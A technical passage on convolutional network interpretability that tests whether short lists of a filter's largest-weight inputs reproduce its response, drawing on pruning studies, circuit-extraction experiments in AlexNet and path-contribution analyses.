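Correcting the bias restores only the average contribution of channels that vary. In the example, the 253 small channels still move the pre-activation with a standard deviation of 1.6. The average pre-activation is only 2.15 above the cut-off, so a summary with a corrected bias will still be wrong about whether the filter fires on some images.

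### Sign and position

Inhibition makes a kernel's influence depend on what else is in the image. Suppose that one channel excites a filter with a weight of 1 and another inhibits it with a weight of −1. The pre-activation is 4 when only the first channel is active, at a level of 4, and zero when both are active at that level. A summary that leaves out the inhibitory channel predicts 4 in both cases, which is wrong for the second. The weights alone don't show how often each kind of image occurs.

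Contributions can also cancel within one kernel. If its left half has positive weights and its right half has negative ones, texture on the left might contribute 5 and texture on the right −5. If the two are equally common in a set of images, the average contribution is zero, so a score based on signed averages would rank the channel last, much as expanded weights hid the texture channel behind the boundary detector. Averaging absolute contributions avoids this.

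Some measurements suggest that such mixtures are common in early layers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. Using 50,000 photographs, they estimated how much each position in each channel raised or lowered the network's score for its top class. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and this link weakened with depth. A very active channel could lower the score. These estimates measure effects on the network's output, so they are only indirect evidence about what drives a single filter.

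In the same measurements, contributions to an image's classification were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, at every layer. For a particular image, a short explanation that lists the channels contributing most may therefore leave out less than an equally short list of the most active channels.

### Scores that take activations into account

The obvious remedy is to multiply each weight by the typical activation of its channel, but "typical" could refer to a channel's level or to how much it varies. Here are three invented channels that feed a 1×1 filter:

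| Channel | Weight | Average activation | Standard deviation | Weight × average | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| R | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

P has the largest weight. Q has the largest product of weight and average activation, so removing it would lower the pre-activation most. R has the largest product of weight and standard deviation of activation, so it contributes most to differences in the response between images. Multiplying a channel by a positive constant and dividing its kernel by the same constant leaves both products unchanged.

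Multiplying a weight by the standard deviation of its input corresponds to a usual precaution in statistics. Ye and colleagues note that anyone who uses penalised regression to pick out important variables must first put them on a common scale. Otherwise, a variable measured in millimetres gets a smaller coefficient than the same variable measured in metres.

When a channel is batch-normalised, $|\gamma_c|$ can be used as a substitute that needs no images, but it describes the channel before the ReLU. If $\gamma_c$ is 1, $\beta_c$ is −3 and the normalised values roughly follow a bell curve, the channel is above zero at only about 0.1% of positions, so a kernel with large weights on that channel would seldom contribute anything.

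Influence scores computed from images depend on which images are used. A wheel channel may be inactive on most photographs but strongly active on pictures of cars. It would look unimportant to the car detector when averaged over the whole dataset, but would probably rank near the top when averaged over images that activate the car detector. Both averages are valid, but anyone reporting one should specify which images it covers.

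Within a single layer, the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to an input activation is the weight, so multiplying gradient by activation (a score known as ActGrad) gives the channel's contribution, which can be computed exactly without gradients. Gradients become useful when there is a non-linearity between the channel and the response, but they can also fail there. Suppose an exciting channel contributes 4 and an inhibiting one contributes −9, with no bias. The pre-activation is −5, so the output and its gradient are both zero. Both channels therefore score zero, although removing the inhibiting one would turn the filter on.

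Melander and colleagues mainly use Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps from a baseline to the actual input. Integrated Gradients wouldn't help in this example if the baseline were zero activation, because the pre-activation is negative at every step.

Loss-based pruning scores, which Hamblin and colleagues adapted to single filters, also take activations into account. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, scores a weight as half its square times the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes. Applied to a 1×1 filter, with half the average squared error in the pre-activation as the loss, it becomes

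$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w_i^2\, \overline{a_i^2},$$

where the bar denotes an average over images. The average of $a_i^2$ equals the squared mean plus the variance, so this score counts both a channel's level and its variation. It is also exactly the error from deleting that one weight. For several deletions at once, the scores don't simply add up, because the errors can reinforce or cancel each other.

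Gonon and colleagues prove that the original score for whole networks doesn't depend on the scale of the channels. They also found that the shortcut they used to estimate the curvature lost this property in practice. Their alternative, path-magnitude, needs no images. It takes every path through the network that includes a given weight, multiplies the absolute weights along each path, and adds up the products. Within one filter, the onward paths are essentially the same for every kernel, so this amounts to multiplying each weight by the total strength of the paths into its source channel. When they pruned 80% of the weights, path-magnitude gave 66.0% accuracy with or without rescaling. But because it uses absolute values, it treats a channel's inputs as reinforcing each other even when they nearly always cancel.

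### Evidence from channel pruning

Engineers remove channels to make networks more efficient, and many of their methods are based on the assumption that small weights matter little. *Structure-Aware Automatic Channel Pruning by Searching with Graph Embedding* (2025) describes the premise of the best-known of these methods as "smaller weights contribute less to the output". Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) introduced that method in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*. They added up the absolute weights of each filter and deleted the filters with the smallest sums, along with their channels.

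Deleting the smallest filters from VGG-16, a classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, cut its computation by 34%. Its error after retraining was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% before the deletion. In most layers, deleting the smallest filters worked better than deleting random ones, and accuracy dropped quickly when the largest were deleted. Choosing filters by the L2 norm instead made almost no difference, so the disagreements between norms in the invented filter may be rare in practice, at least for whole filters.

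These results support top-k summaries less than they seem to. Li and colleagues measured the filter that produces a channel, whereas a summary ranks the kernels that take that channel as input. They judged success by classification accuracy, and retraining allowed the remaining filters to compensate for the deleted ones. Some of the network was also redundant, since each layer with 512 channels could lose at least 60% of its filters without reducing accuracy, even before retraining.

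Li and colleagues also compared their norm with scores based on activations over the whole training set. The norm did better than four of these scores, but a fifth, based on the standard deviation within each channel, matched or beat it until about 60% of the filters had been removed. They recorded the activations before batch normalisation, which their VGG-16 applied after every convolution, so the activation scores included an arbitrary scale that the next step removed. The norm includes the same scale, which makes its success harder to explain. Perhaps training tends to shrink filters that the network hardly uses, in which case the norm could help identify filters to remove without measuring their influence.

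A more recent comparison by Safaai and colleagues suggests that this clue's value depends on the network. They pruned three kinds of classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then retrained them briefly. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against computation removed, so higher is better.

| Score used to choose channels | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
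| L2 norm of the weights | 0.454 | 0.706 | 0.420 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.402 | 0.600 | 0.442 |
| Best score based on input variation and overlap between channels | 0.774 | 0.611 | 0.564 |

The norm alone was the best guide on VGG-16 and a poor one on the other two networks. Safaai and colleagues connect this to the Rayleigh quotient, which varies much less between channels in VGG-16 than in MobileNetV2. This fits the variance formula, since the norm is a good substitute for variance when the Rayleigh quotient, the other factor, stays roughly constant. Part of the gap may instead come from their procedure, which applied one cut-off to all layers together, so differences in scale between layers could have made the norm a worse guide. This problem would not affect a top-k summary, which makes no comparisons between layers.

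Other recent work on pruning is divided. *ISCS* (2025), which studies image-compression networks, argues that the importance of parameters correlates strongly with the importance of channels, because pruning unimportant parameters often removes the matching channels too. This is weak evidence, since a method can delete a channel whether or not it mattered. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) notes that researchers have no widely accepted rule for ranking filters, and lets an algorithm choose among several.

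Pruning methods still use size, often with corrections. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) ranks channels by an L2 norm and rescales the scores within each layer because raw scales may differ between layers. The rescaling makes layers comparable but, apart from ties at the extremes, keeps the order within each layer, so a similar step wouldn't change a top-k summary. The main score in *Spectral Complex Autoencoder Pruning* (2026) ignores scale and could discard a channel with a strong response, so the method adds the L1 norm.

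Maroudis and Xydis (2025), in *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression*, tested more directly whether activations add anything to weights. They recorded only whether the activation at each position in a channel was above zero, and scored the channel by how much this pattern differed between images. Rescaling a channel can't affect this score. Combining it with a weight-based score shrank networks up to ten times further than the weight-based score alone, with an average performance loss of about 1%. This suggests that weight size doesn't fully capture what a channel does on real images.

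## How much of a filter's response a few connections reproduce

Hamblin and colleagues made an early direct measurement of how much of a filter's behaviour a small set of connections preserves. They chose one filter at a time, deleted most of the kernels that lead to it, left the surviving weights unchanged, and compared the filter's responses before and after. Engineers who prune a network, by contrast, usually retrain it and check how well it classifies. The sets in this study include connections from every layer between the pixels and the filter, whereas a top-k summary covers only the filter's own inputs. This difference affects how to interpret almost every result.

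### Searching for a small circuit

Let $T$ be a set of kernels from any layer up to and including the target filter's. Let $\Delta(T)$ be the shortfall defined in the first section, the total absolute difference between the filter's full response and its response with only $T$ in place. The problem is then

$$\min_{T} \Delta(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest number of kernels allowed. Every kernel either keeps its trained weights or becomes zero. The researchers ruled out retraining because they wanted circuits that the network already contains, and a retrained circuit could produce the same response by new means.

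Nobody can test every possible set of kernels, because there are too many. For one filter discussed below, there are about $4 \times 10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. Hamblin and colleagues therefore estimated how much the response would change if each kernel alone were removed, and kept the $\kappa$ kernels with the highest scores. This method is fast but ignores interactions between kernels. For example, two kernels that always cancel each other can both get high scores, even though removing both would change nothing.

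### Four ways to score a kernel

Take a kernel with $n$ weights $w_{ij}$. As it slides across its input channel, it produces a map with a value $a_p$ at each of $P$ positions. With $f$ as the response of the target filter, three of the scores are

$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\Big|a_p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_p}\Big|, \qquad S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\Big|w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}}\Big|, \qquad S_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|.$$

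ActGrad multiplies the gradient by $a_p$ to estimate how much the response would change if $a_p$ fell to zero. The estimate is exact when the response changes linearly with $a_p$. SNIP makes the same estimate for each weight. The baseline is the magnitude score, which is the mean absolute weight from the first section.

A filter responds to an image with a whole map, so the researchers took $f$ to be the sum of the absolute values in that map. For a kernel that leads directly into the target filter, the gradient in ActGrad is then either 1 or −1, and the score is simply the kernel's average absolute contribution. The invented filter from the first section shows how the scores can differ at a single position:

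| Kernel | Magnitude | SNIP | ActGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 8 |

ActGrad ranks kernel C first because C contributes most. SNIP ranks B first, as magnitude does. B's positive and negative weights largely cancel at this position, but SNIP adds up the absolute values of the weights' effects. Over a whole map, SNIP can also underrate a weight that raises the response in one place and lowers it in another, because that weight's gradient can be near zero.

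SNIP estimates a kernel's importance in the full network, but a kernel may matter more or less once most of the others are gone. The fourth score, FORCE, addresses this by alternating between computing SNIP and deleting some kernels, in ten rounds in these experiments. Cutting 12,864 kernels to 13 this way would mean keeping about half of the remaining kernels in each round. Hamblin and colleagues point out that repeating the estimate carries a risk, because each round selects kernels to preserve the response of the already damaged circuit, which may have drifted from the original response.

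### What the circuits preserved

The researchers tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet: VGG11, InceptionV1, ResNet-18, and two versions of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers. They had trained the second AlexNet further with a penalty that pushed whole kernels towards zero, and this extra training lowered its accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. In each network they picked 60 random filters, spread evenly from the third convolutional layer to the last.

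For each filter, they summed the scores over 2,000 random ImageNet images, two from each class. They built circuits at 13 sizes, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the relevant kernels, which are those with a path to the target filter. They then calculated the absolute Pearson correlation between each circuit's responses to the 2,000 images and the original filter's.

All three gradient-based scores preserved the response better than magnitude did, even in the AlexNet with the penalty, where training had already shrunk many of the less useful kernels. ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead at some sizes, so FORCE's extra rounds seem to have helped little. The researchers plot these comparisons for the median filter, which hides large differences between filters.

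To see those differences, they used ActGrad to extract circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the version with the penalty, every filter's circuit had a correlation above 0.99 with the original when it kept half of the relevant kernels. At around 20% and below, the correlations varied increasingly across filters. Some stayed high even with 0.1% of the kernels, while others fell quickly.

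The result at 50% is less impressive than it sounds. By the researchers' count, the penalty had left only 54% to 63% of the kernels in each of the last three layers with a mean absolute weight above 0.001. For a filter in the last layer, about 39% of all relevant kernels were already close to zero. A circuit that keeps half of the relevant kernels could omit all of these and fewer than a fifth of the others.

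The results at the smallest sizes are also difficult to interpret. If a circuit loses every kernel at some layer, nothing from the image can reach the target filter. This happened to 5.7% of the circuits that kept 1% of the kernels, 29.8% of those that kept 0.5%, and 80.7% of those that kept 0.1%. The researchers gave every disconnected circuit a correlation of zero. Some of these filters may be impossible to simplify that far, but others may have failed only because the method kept too many of the few allowed kernels in one layer.

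Kernels in some layers tend to score higher than kernels in others, so the number kept in each layer depends on whether the scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. In a check on 20 filters, with 10% of the kernels kept overall, using the unscaled scores kept nearly the whole first layer, while using the rescaled scores kept only 35% to 60% of it. The choice is debatable, since rescaling improved the correlation for some filters and worsened it for others.

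### A filter drawn with 13 kernels

The most striking example is conv3:56, a filter in AlexNet's third layer. Of the 12,864 kernels relevant to it, Hamblin and colleagues found a circuit of just 13 whose responses correlate highly with the original filter's. With so few kernels, every connection fits in one diagram, and by following the thickest lines they conclude that the filter mainly checks for a magenta dot slightly to the right of centre. The filter's feature visualisation is much more elaborate and could easily have suggested a more complicated function.

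The number of kernels in this case also limits the number of direct inputs. A third-layer filter in this version of AlexNet has 192 direct inputs, each from a different second-layer filter. In a working circuit, each second-layer filter needs one kernel connecting it to the third-layer filter and at least one connecting it to the first layer. The circuit also needs at least one kernel connecting the first layer to the pixels. A circuit with $d$ direct inputs therefore needs at least $2d + 1$ kernels. With 13 kernels, $d$ is at most 6, so six or fewer of this filter's 192 direct inputs, themselves computed by a drastically reduced network, were enough to track its response.

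By this measure, a very short list of inputs can come close to reproducing the response of at least one real filter. But the researchers chose conv3:56 as an illustration. They also picked its six inputs with ActGrad, which uses activations, so the six inputs with the largest weights might have been different.

### Why magnitude lost

The magnitude baseline's poor performance is not strong evidence against top-k summaries, because the main reason Hamblin and colleagues give for it doesn't apply to them. Suppose a large kernel leads into an early filter, but only a tiny kernel leads from there to the target. Ranking by magnitude would keep the large kernel although it can barely affect the target, whereas a gradient-based score reflects the weak link. A top-k summary covers only the kernels that lead directly into the target, so there is no later link for magnitude to miss.

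Magnitude had two further disadvantages. It ignores the target filter when ranking kernels in earlier layers, so two filters in the same layer get nearly the same earlier circuit, even if one detects fur and the other wheels. It also compares weights across layers, which may have hurt the norm in the previous section's pruning comparison too. Ranking the kernels within a single filter avoids both problems.

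A large weight on a channel with little activation still contributes little. The experiment doesn't show how much of magnitude's disadvantage came from this and how much from its problems with earlier layers.

The percentages in the experiment are also of little use for judging the length of a top-k list. A filter in AlexNet's last layer has 256 direct inputs, which are 0.14% of the roughly 185,000 relevant kernels that contribute to its response. A circuit with 1% of the kernels can therefore include every direct input. Such a circuit could track the original closely even if the filter needs all of its direct inputs, and it could fail because of damage in earlier layers that is unrelated to which inputs the filter uses.

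### What correlation leaves out

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship, regardless of differences in scale and offset. Hamblin and colleagues also dropped the sign, so their score is the same whether one set rises or falls as the other rises. They justify using this score by noting that anyone could easily recover the original responses from responses that correlate perfectly with them. An experimenter with both sets of numbers can do this, but the rest of the network uses the response without correcting it.

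For their experiments on small groups of similar images, the researchers used a different measure, the average absolute difference between the two responses divided by the average original response. Zero means a perfect match. The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a filter's pre-activations on four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and compare four invented circuits:

| Circuit | Responses | Correlation, sign dropped | Normalised difference |
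|---|---|---|---|
| Half the size | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shifted down by 10 | −8, −6, −4, −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversed | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Slightly wrong everywhere | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 0.89 | 0.2 |

The last circuit has the worst correlation and the smallest normalised difference. The second circuit has a perfect correlation, but after the ReLU it would output zero on all four images. Downward shifts like this are likely when a circuit drops many small positive contributions, as in the previous section's calculation for a filter with 253 small weights. The researchers could have noticed a filter's output dropping to zero if they had correlated outputs after the ReLU, but they seem to have used values before it, since they report negative activations for one of the filters in the same paper.

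Normalised difference also has a weakness, because it divides by the average response. This works when all the chosen images excite the filter strongly, as they did when Hamblin and colleagues used it. On random images, a filter's average pre-activation can be close to zero, which makes the ratio enormous, or far below zero, like that of the curve detector in the first section, which makes the ratio negative. Over a broad set of images, the error relative to the spread of the original responses would be more informative, because it stays meaningful at any average and still reflects a shift in the responses.

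Both measures depend on the choice of images. Two images per class are too few to test a filter that responds mainly to one breed of dog, because a circuit could lose this response without lowering the correlation much. The researchers also tested the circuits on the same images they had used to score the kernels. This probably inflates the results only slightly, since they didn't adjust any weights to fit those images, but separate test images would have shown by how much.

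### Circuits for whole categories

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) tested on new images and used a score based on what the network does with the response. They extended the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each ImageNet category. Each unit produces a number, and the network chooses the category with the highest number.

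As with ActGrad, they scored connections by activation times gradient, then removed them starting with the lowest scores. To test a circuit for a class such as "terrier", they replaced the terrier unit's normal output with the circuit's and left the other 999 outputs alone. They counted how often the network correctly chose "terrier" and subtracted how often it chose "terrier" for other images. They pruned until this difference fell below a chosen limit, first in the fully connected layers at the end of the network and then in the convolutional layers.

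On 30 new images per category, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a small loss, so the size of the circuits is more informative than their accuracy. The average "sparsity" was 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points across categories. Andrade and Konkle don't specify whether this is the share of connections kept or removed, though Hamblin and colleagues use the word for the share kept. Either way, an average circuit contained roughly half of the connections, which is far too many for anyone to read.

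Even this result required the researchers to adjust the unit's bias in every circuit to get the best score, because pruning can shift a unit's output up or down on all images. Without the adjustment, a circuit that distinguished terriers from other dogs well could fail because its output was always too low for terriers to be chosen. The corrected score measures how well the remaining connections separate the category from others, but excludes errors in the overall level of the response.

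When judged by accuracy, the same size of error in a filter's response can also look harmless for one category and serious for another. The circuit's output for a category can be quite wrong without changing the answer, as long as it is still higher than the other 999 when it should be. But when two categories are nearly tied, a tiny error can change the answer.

### Neurons, edges and paths

All of these experiments delete connections and observe what survives. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, leave the network intact and divide its output among its parts. They start with paths. A path passes through one neuron in each layer, from an input pixel to the output. Let $A_i^l$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and let the input change gradually from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image,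 to the actual image $x$. The contribution of the path through neurons $i_0, i_1, \dots, i_L$ is

$$C_{i_0, \dots, i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,(x_{i_0} - x'_{i_0})\, d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Each gradient measures how strongly one neuron affects the next at that stage. In a network with no non-linearities, the formula reduces to the change in the pixel multiplied by all the weights along the path. With a ReLU, a path counts only during the stages when every neuron on it is active.

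The contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. A neuron's contribution is the sum over all paths through it, and an edge's contribution is the sum over all paths that use it. The contributions of all the neurons in a layer, or of all the edges between two layers, therefore add up to the same total, so one can count how many neurons or edges are needed to cover a given share of that total.

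Liu and colleagues measured this in a small fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The last column below shows their shares multiplied by the number of parts.

| Part | Total number | Share that covers half the output | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one hidden layer | 128 | Close to 10% | 13 |
| Edges between two hidden layers | 16,384 | Around 1% | 160 |
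| Paths | 1.6 billion | Under 0.1% | Up to 1.6 million |

The paper concludes that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths. That is correct as a proportion, but a proportion is a poor guide to how simple an explanation is when the totals differ so much. Someone reading the explanation cares about the length of the list, and 13 neurons make a much shorter list than a million paths.

Parts that cover half the output also may not produce half of it alone. Contributions can be negative. If four neurons contribute 6, 5, −4 and −3, the total is 4, and the first neuron "covers" 150% of it. The contributions are also measured in the intact network, where the omitted neurons help determine which ReLUs are active. Coverage therefore divides up a response that has already occurred, and testing whether the chosen parts are sufficient would still require removing the rest.

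The paper measures this cancellation in a convolutional network that models nerve cells in the retina of a mouse. The network has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so there are 256 routes that pass through one channel in each layer. For one cell, at a moment of peak firing, three of the 256 routes combined into a pattern that correlated at 0.95 with the cell's receptive field (the pattern of light and dark it was most sensitive to at that moment). Yet across the 36 cells in the model, the combined size of the positive and negative contributions was typically 6.2 times the size of the net result. A few routes can thus give the right pattern, but the level of the response depends on the balance among many routes.

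The car detector may work in a similar way. Liu and colleagues, citing *Zoom In*, write that windows above and wheels below excite it, while the same features in the opposite positions inhibit it. That would make it like the stricter of the two invented car detectors in the second section, which rejects a jumble of car parts.

### Keeping only the direct inputs

The measurements closest to a test of a top-k summary come from engineers who wanted faster networks. Luo, Wu and Lin (2017), in *ThiNet*, chose which channels to keep by how well they reproduce the pre-activations of the next layer. They sampled outputs of that layer at random positions on many images and recorded how much each input channel had contributed to each one. With $z_{i,c}$ as the contribution of channel $c$ to sample $i$, the aim is to find a set $R$ of channels to remove that makes

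$$\sum_i \Big(\sum_{c \in R} z_{i,c}\Big)^2$$

as small as possible. This is the squared error in the pre-activation when the removed channels become zero, so it corresponds closely to the reproduction claim from the first section. It also counts shifts in the average, which correlation ignores.

Finding the best set would again take too long, so the method removes one channel at a time, always choosing the one that adds the least error given those already removed. This can miss the best set. Suppose three channels always contribute 5, −5 and 1, and two must be removed. Removing the first two causes no error because they cancel. The step-by-step method instead removes the third channel and then the second, which leaves a squared error of 16 per sample.

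Luo and colleagues tried several ways of choosing channels on a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 species of birds. When they removed 60% of the filters in the first layer, without retraining, the network reached the following accuracies:

| Rule for choosing which channels to keep | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Largest sum of absolute weights | 40.99% |
| Random | 51.26% |
| Best reconstruction of the next layer | 68.24% |
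| The same, with the remaining kernels rescaled to fit | 70.75% |

In this layer, choosing by weight did worse than choosing at random. But, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the rule ranked the filters that produce the channels, and the results measure classification performance rather than how closely a filter's response was reproduced.

He, Zhang and Sun (2017), in *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by another method. They used LASSO regression, which gave each input channel a coefficient and fitted the coefficients to reproduce the next layer's output, with a penalty that forces many of them to zero. They then refitted the weights of the surviving channels by least squares. On single layers of VGG-16, this selection consistently beat choosing channels by weight size, which was sometimes worse than keeping the first $k$ channels in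 storage order. They suggest that channels from filters with large weights may be strongly correlated and so carry much of the same information.

Refitting makes such results hard to apply to explanations. If a wheel channel and a tyre channel nearly always rise together, the fit can drop the tyre channel and raise the weight on the wheel channel. The layer then produces almost the same output from fewer inputs, even though the original filter used both. The result shows how much information the kept channels carry about the response. At their original weights, those channels would reproduce the response at most that well.

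Both methods also choose a single set of channels for all the filters in a layer, which has the opposite effect. A car detector may need wheels and a dog detector may need fur, so the shared set has to include both, while each filter alone might need far fewer channels. Other pruning methods have the same limitation. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one that searches for the filters whose removal changes the next layer's maps the least. *PruneNet* (2020) starts with a formula for a single filter but uses it to score channels for the whole layer. The formula estimates a channel's contribution to the variance of the response as $\gamma_c^2 \lVert w_c \rVert_2^2$, the square of the scale-corrected norm from the previous section.

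He et al. tried selecting inputs separately for each filter in the first layer of each block of ResNet-50. At double the speed, this gave accuracy half a percentage point higher than using the same inputs for all filters in the layer (counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five guesses). The advantage disappeared after retraining, and the irregular connections needed special software, so they dropped the idea. They reported only the network's accuracy, not how well each filter's response was preserved.

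None of these studies keeps just the $k$ direct inputs with the largest kernels, leaves the earlier layers intact, and plots how much of the filter's response those inputs reproduce as $k$ grows. There may be no published study that does. The experiment would take little work because it needs only the contributions that Luo and colleagues recorded. For each filter, one could add the contributions of the top $k$ channels by kernel norm to the average contributions of the other channels, then compare the sum with the full pre-activation on new images. Repeating this with channels ranked by average absolute contribution, and again in random order, would show how much accuracy is lost by ranking channels by weight instead of contribution, and whether ranking by weight is better than chance.

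## Filters with several functions, and explanations in other units

The experiment outlined at the end of the last section would give an average over many images. That average could hide a filter that relies on some channels for one kind of image and on quite different ones for another. The likeliest case is a polysemantic filter, which responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Here is an invented one with 1×1 kernels, so that each channel has a single weight:

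| Input channel | Weight | Activation, terrier | Activation, metal cylinder | Contribution, terrier | Contribution, metal cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Snout | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Horizontal lines | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Metallic shine | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The top-2 summary lists fur and snouts. It reproduces the full 9 for terriers and gives 0 for cylinders, so its score depends on how many terriers and cylinders are in the test set. A top-4 summary reproduces both responses but omits how the four channels combine, so the same list can describe filters that behave very differently. With a bias of −5, the filter outputs 4 for either a terrier or a cylinder. With a bias of −10, it outputs 0 for either one alone and 8 when both are present at the same position.

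### Separate circuits for terriers and metal cylinders

The invented filter is modelled on conv5:9, a filter in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet that Hamblin and colleagues trained with a penalty on its kernels. The image patches that excite it most are terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. These patches may share a visual property that people overlook because dogs and cylinders seem different, or the filter may combine two separate computations, which would let the network do more with the same number of channels. If there is a shared property, a circuit that preserves the response to terriers should also preserve the response to cylinders.

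To find such filters, the researchers took the 300 image patches that activated each filter most strongly, at most one per image, and recorded how all the filters in that layer responded to them. A clustering program searched these records for distinct groups and rarely found more than two. A filter became a candidate if it responded strongly to all 300 patches while the layer as a whole split them into groups.

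The researchers then used ActGrad to build one circuit from the terrier patches and another from the cylinder patches. They tested each at 70 sizes, from 50% of the relevant kernels down to 0.5%, and measured the normalised difference from the original activations. Each circuit preserved the response to its own category with few kernels left, but the response to the other category broke down sooner. At some sizes, a circuit still responded normally to terriers but not to cylinders, or the reverse, which is evidence against the filter responding to a property that both share.

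To check whether a circuit built from a small set of images simply fits those images better than any others, the researchers mixed the terriers and cylinders, split them at random into two halves, and built a circuit from each half. Each circuit preserved responses to the other half about as well as responses to its own, and the two circuits overlapped heavily in every layer. The separation in the main experiment therefore comes from the categories.

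Overlap is the number of kernels in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, measured on the smallest circuits whose normalised difference stayed below 0.15. The terrier and cylinder circuits seem to share their first-layer kernels, which handle simple patterns such as edges, and to diverge in later layers. The divergence near the end matters most for a top-k summary, because the last layer of kernels connects the filter to its direct inputs. The weights of those kernels are the same for every image, so ranking inputs by weight can't identify which ones belong to which category. ActGrad can identify them because it uses activations on chosen images.

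The same analysis separated the two functions of conv5:161, which responds to monkey faces and written text. It is unclear how common such filters are. The search selected filters for which the images that activated them most strongly had different effects on the rest of the layer, so some difference between the circuits was expected. The penalty during training may also have made small, separate circuits easier to find than in an ordinary network.

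### A circle detector made from arcs

A filter's separate circuits can have related functions. Hamblin and colleagues also studied conv4:53, an AlexNet filter that appears to detect concentric circles. They drew 90-degree arcs with many radii and orientations and recorded the filter's activation for each. The filter responded positively to most of them, with regular peaks as the orientation and radius changed.

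The researchers chose one arc that produced a peak, built a circuit from that arc alone, and tested it on all the others. The circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes at the same orientation, but no longer to arcs at other orientations. A second circuit, built from an arc at another angle, behaved the same way around its own orientation. The overlap between the two circuits was below 0.1. If each had 100 kernels, they would share at most 18.

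A drawing of one arc probably activates few channels, so some of this separation may come from the simplicity of the drawings. But each circuit worked for sizes that the researchers hadn't used to build it, so it wasn't specific to one drawing. The result is consistent with a circle detector that adds up evidence from separate pieces of curve. A top-k summary of such a filter might cover only a few angles and make it look like an arc detector. A complete list of its inputs would be long, but "curves at every angle around a centre" describes them in a few words, whereas no such phrase is available for the terrier filter.

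Square corners produced negative activations at every size and angle. This suggests that the filter has connections that stop it from responding to squares, much as a car detector might have negative weights for wheels in the wrong place. Circuits built from corners at different angles also had an overlap below 0.1, but they preserved the inhibition from corners rotated by 90 degrees. The researchers suggest that this is because rotating a corner by 90 degrees gives the same picture as sliding one of its two lines, and a convolution detects a line wherever it is.

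### What the strongest images leave out

Besides feature visualisations, researchers often use the images that excite a channel most to label it. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a channel's effect on the network those images account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and compared the network's predictions on ImageNet's validation images with and without that channel.

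Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the full network classifies image $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $L(x)$ be its loss on that image. A tilde marks the same quantities with channel $k$ set to zero. The channel's impact on the image is

$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r(x) - \tilde r(x)}{\sum_j r(x_j)} - \frac{L(x) - \tilde L(x)}{\sum_j L(x_j)}\right).$$

A positive impact means that the channel helps the network with this image. The researchers then sorted the $n$ images from the channel's highest average activation to its lowest, and defined Top Impact as the share of total absolute impact that comes from the first fraction $\beta$:

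$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i \le n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, $TI_k(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages over channels were:

| Most activating images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
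| 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about 7.6 times the average impact, but together these images account for only about 1.5% of the total. Oikarinen and Weng point out that MILAN, an automatic labelling method, uses just the top 15 images. A label based on those 15 may describe them perfectly and still leave out almost everything else the channel does.

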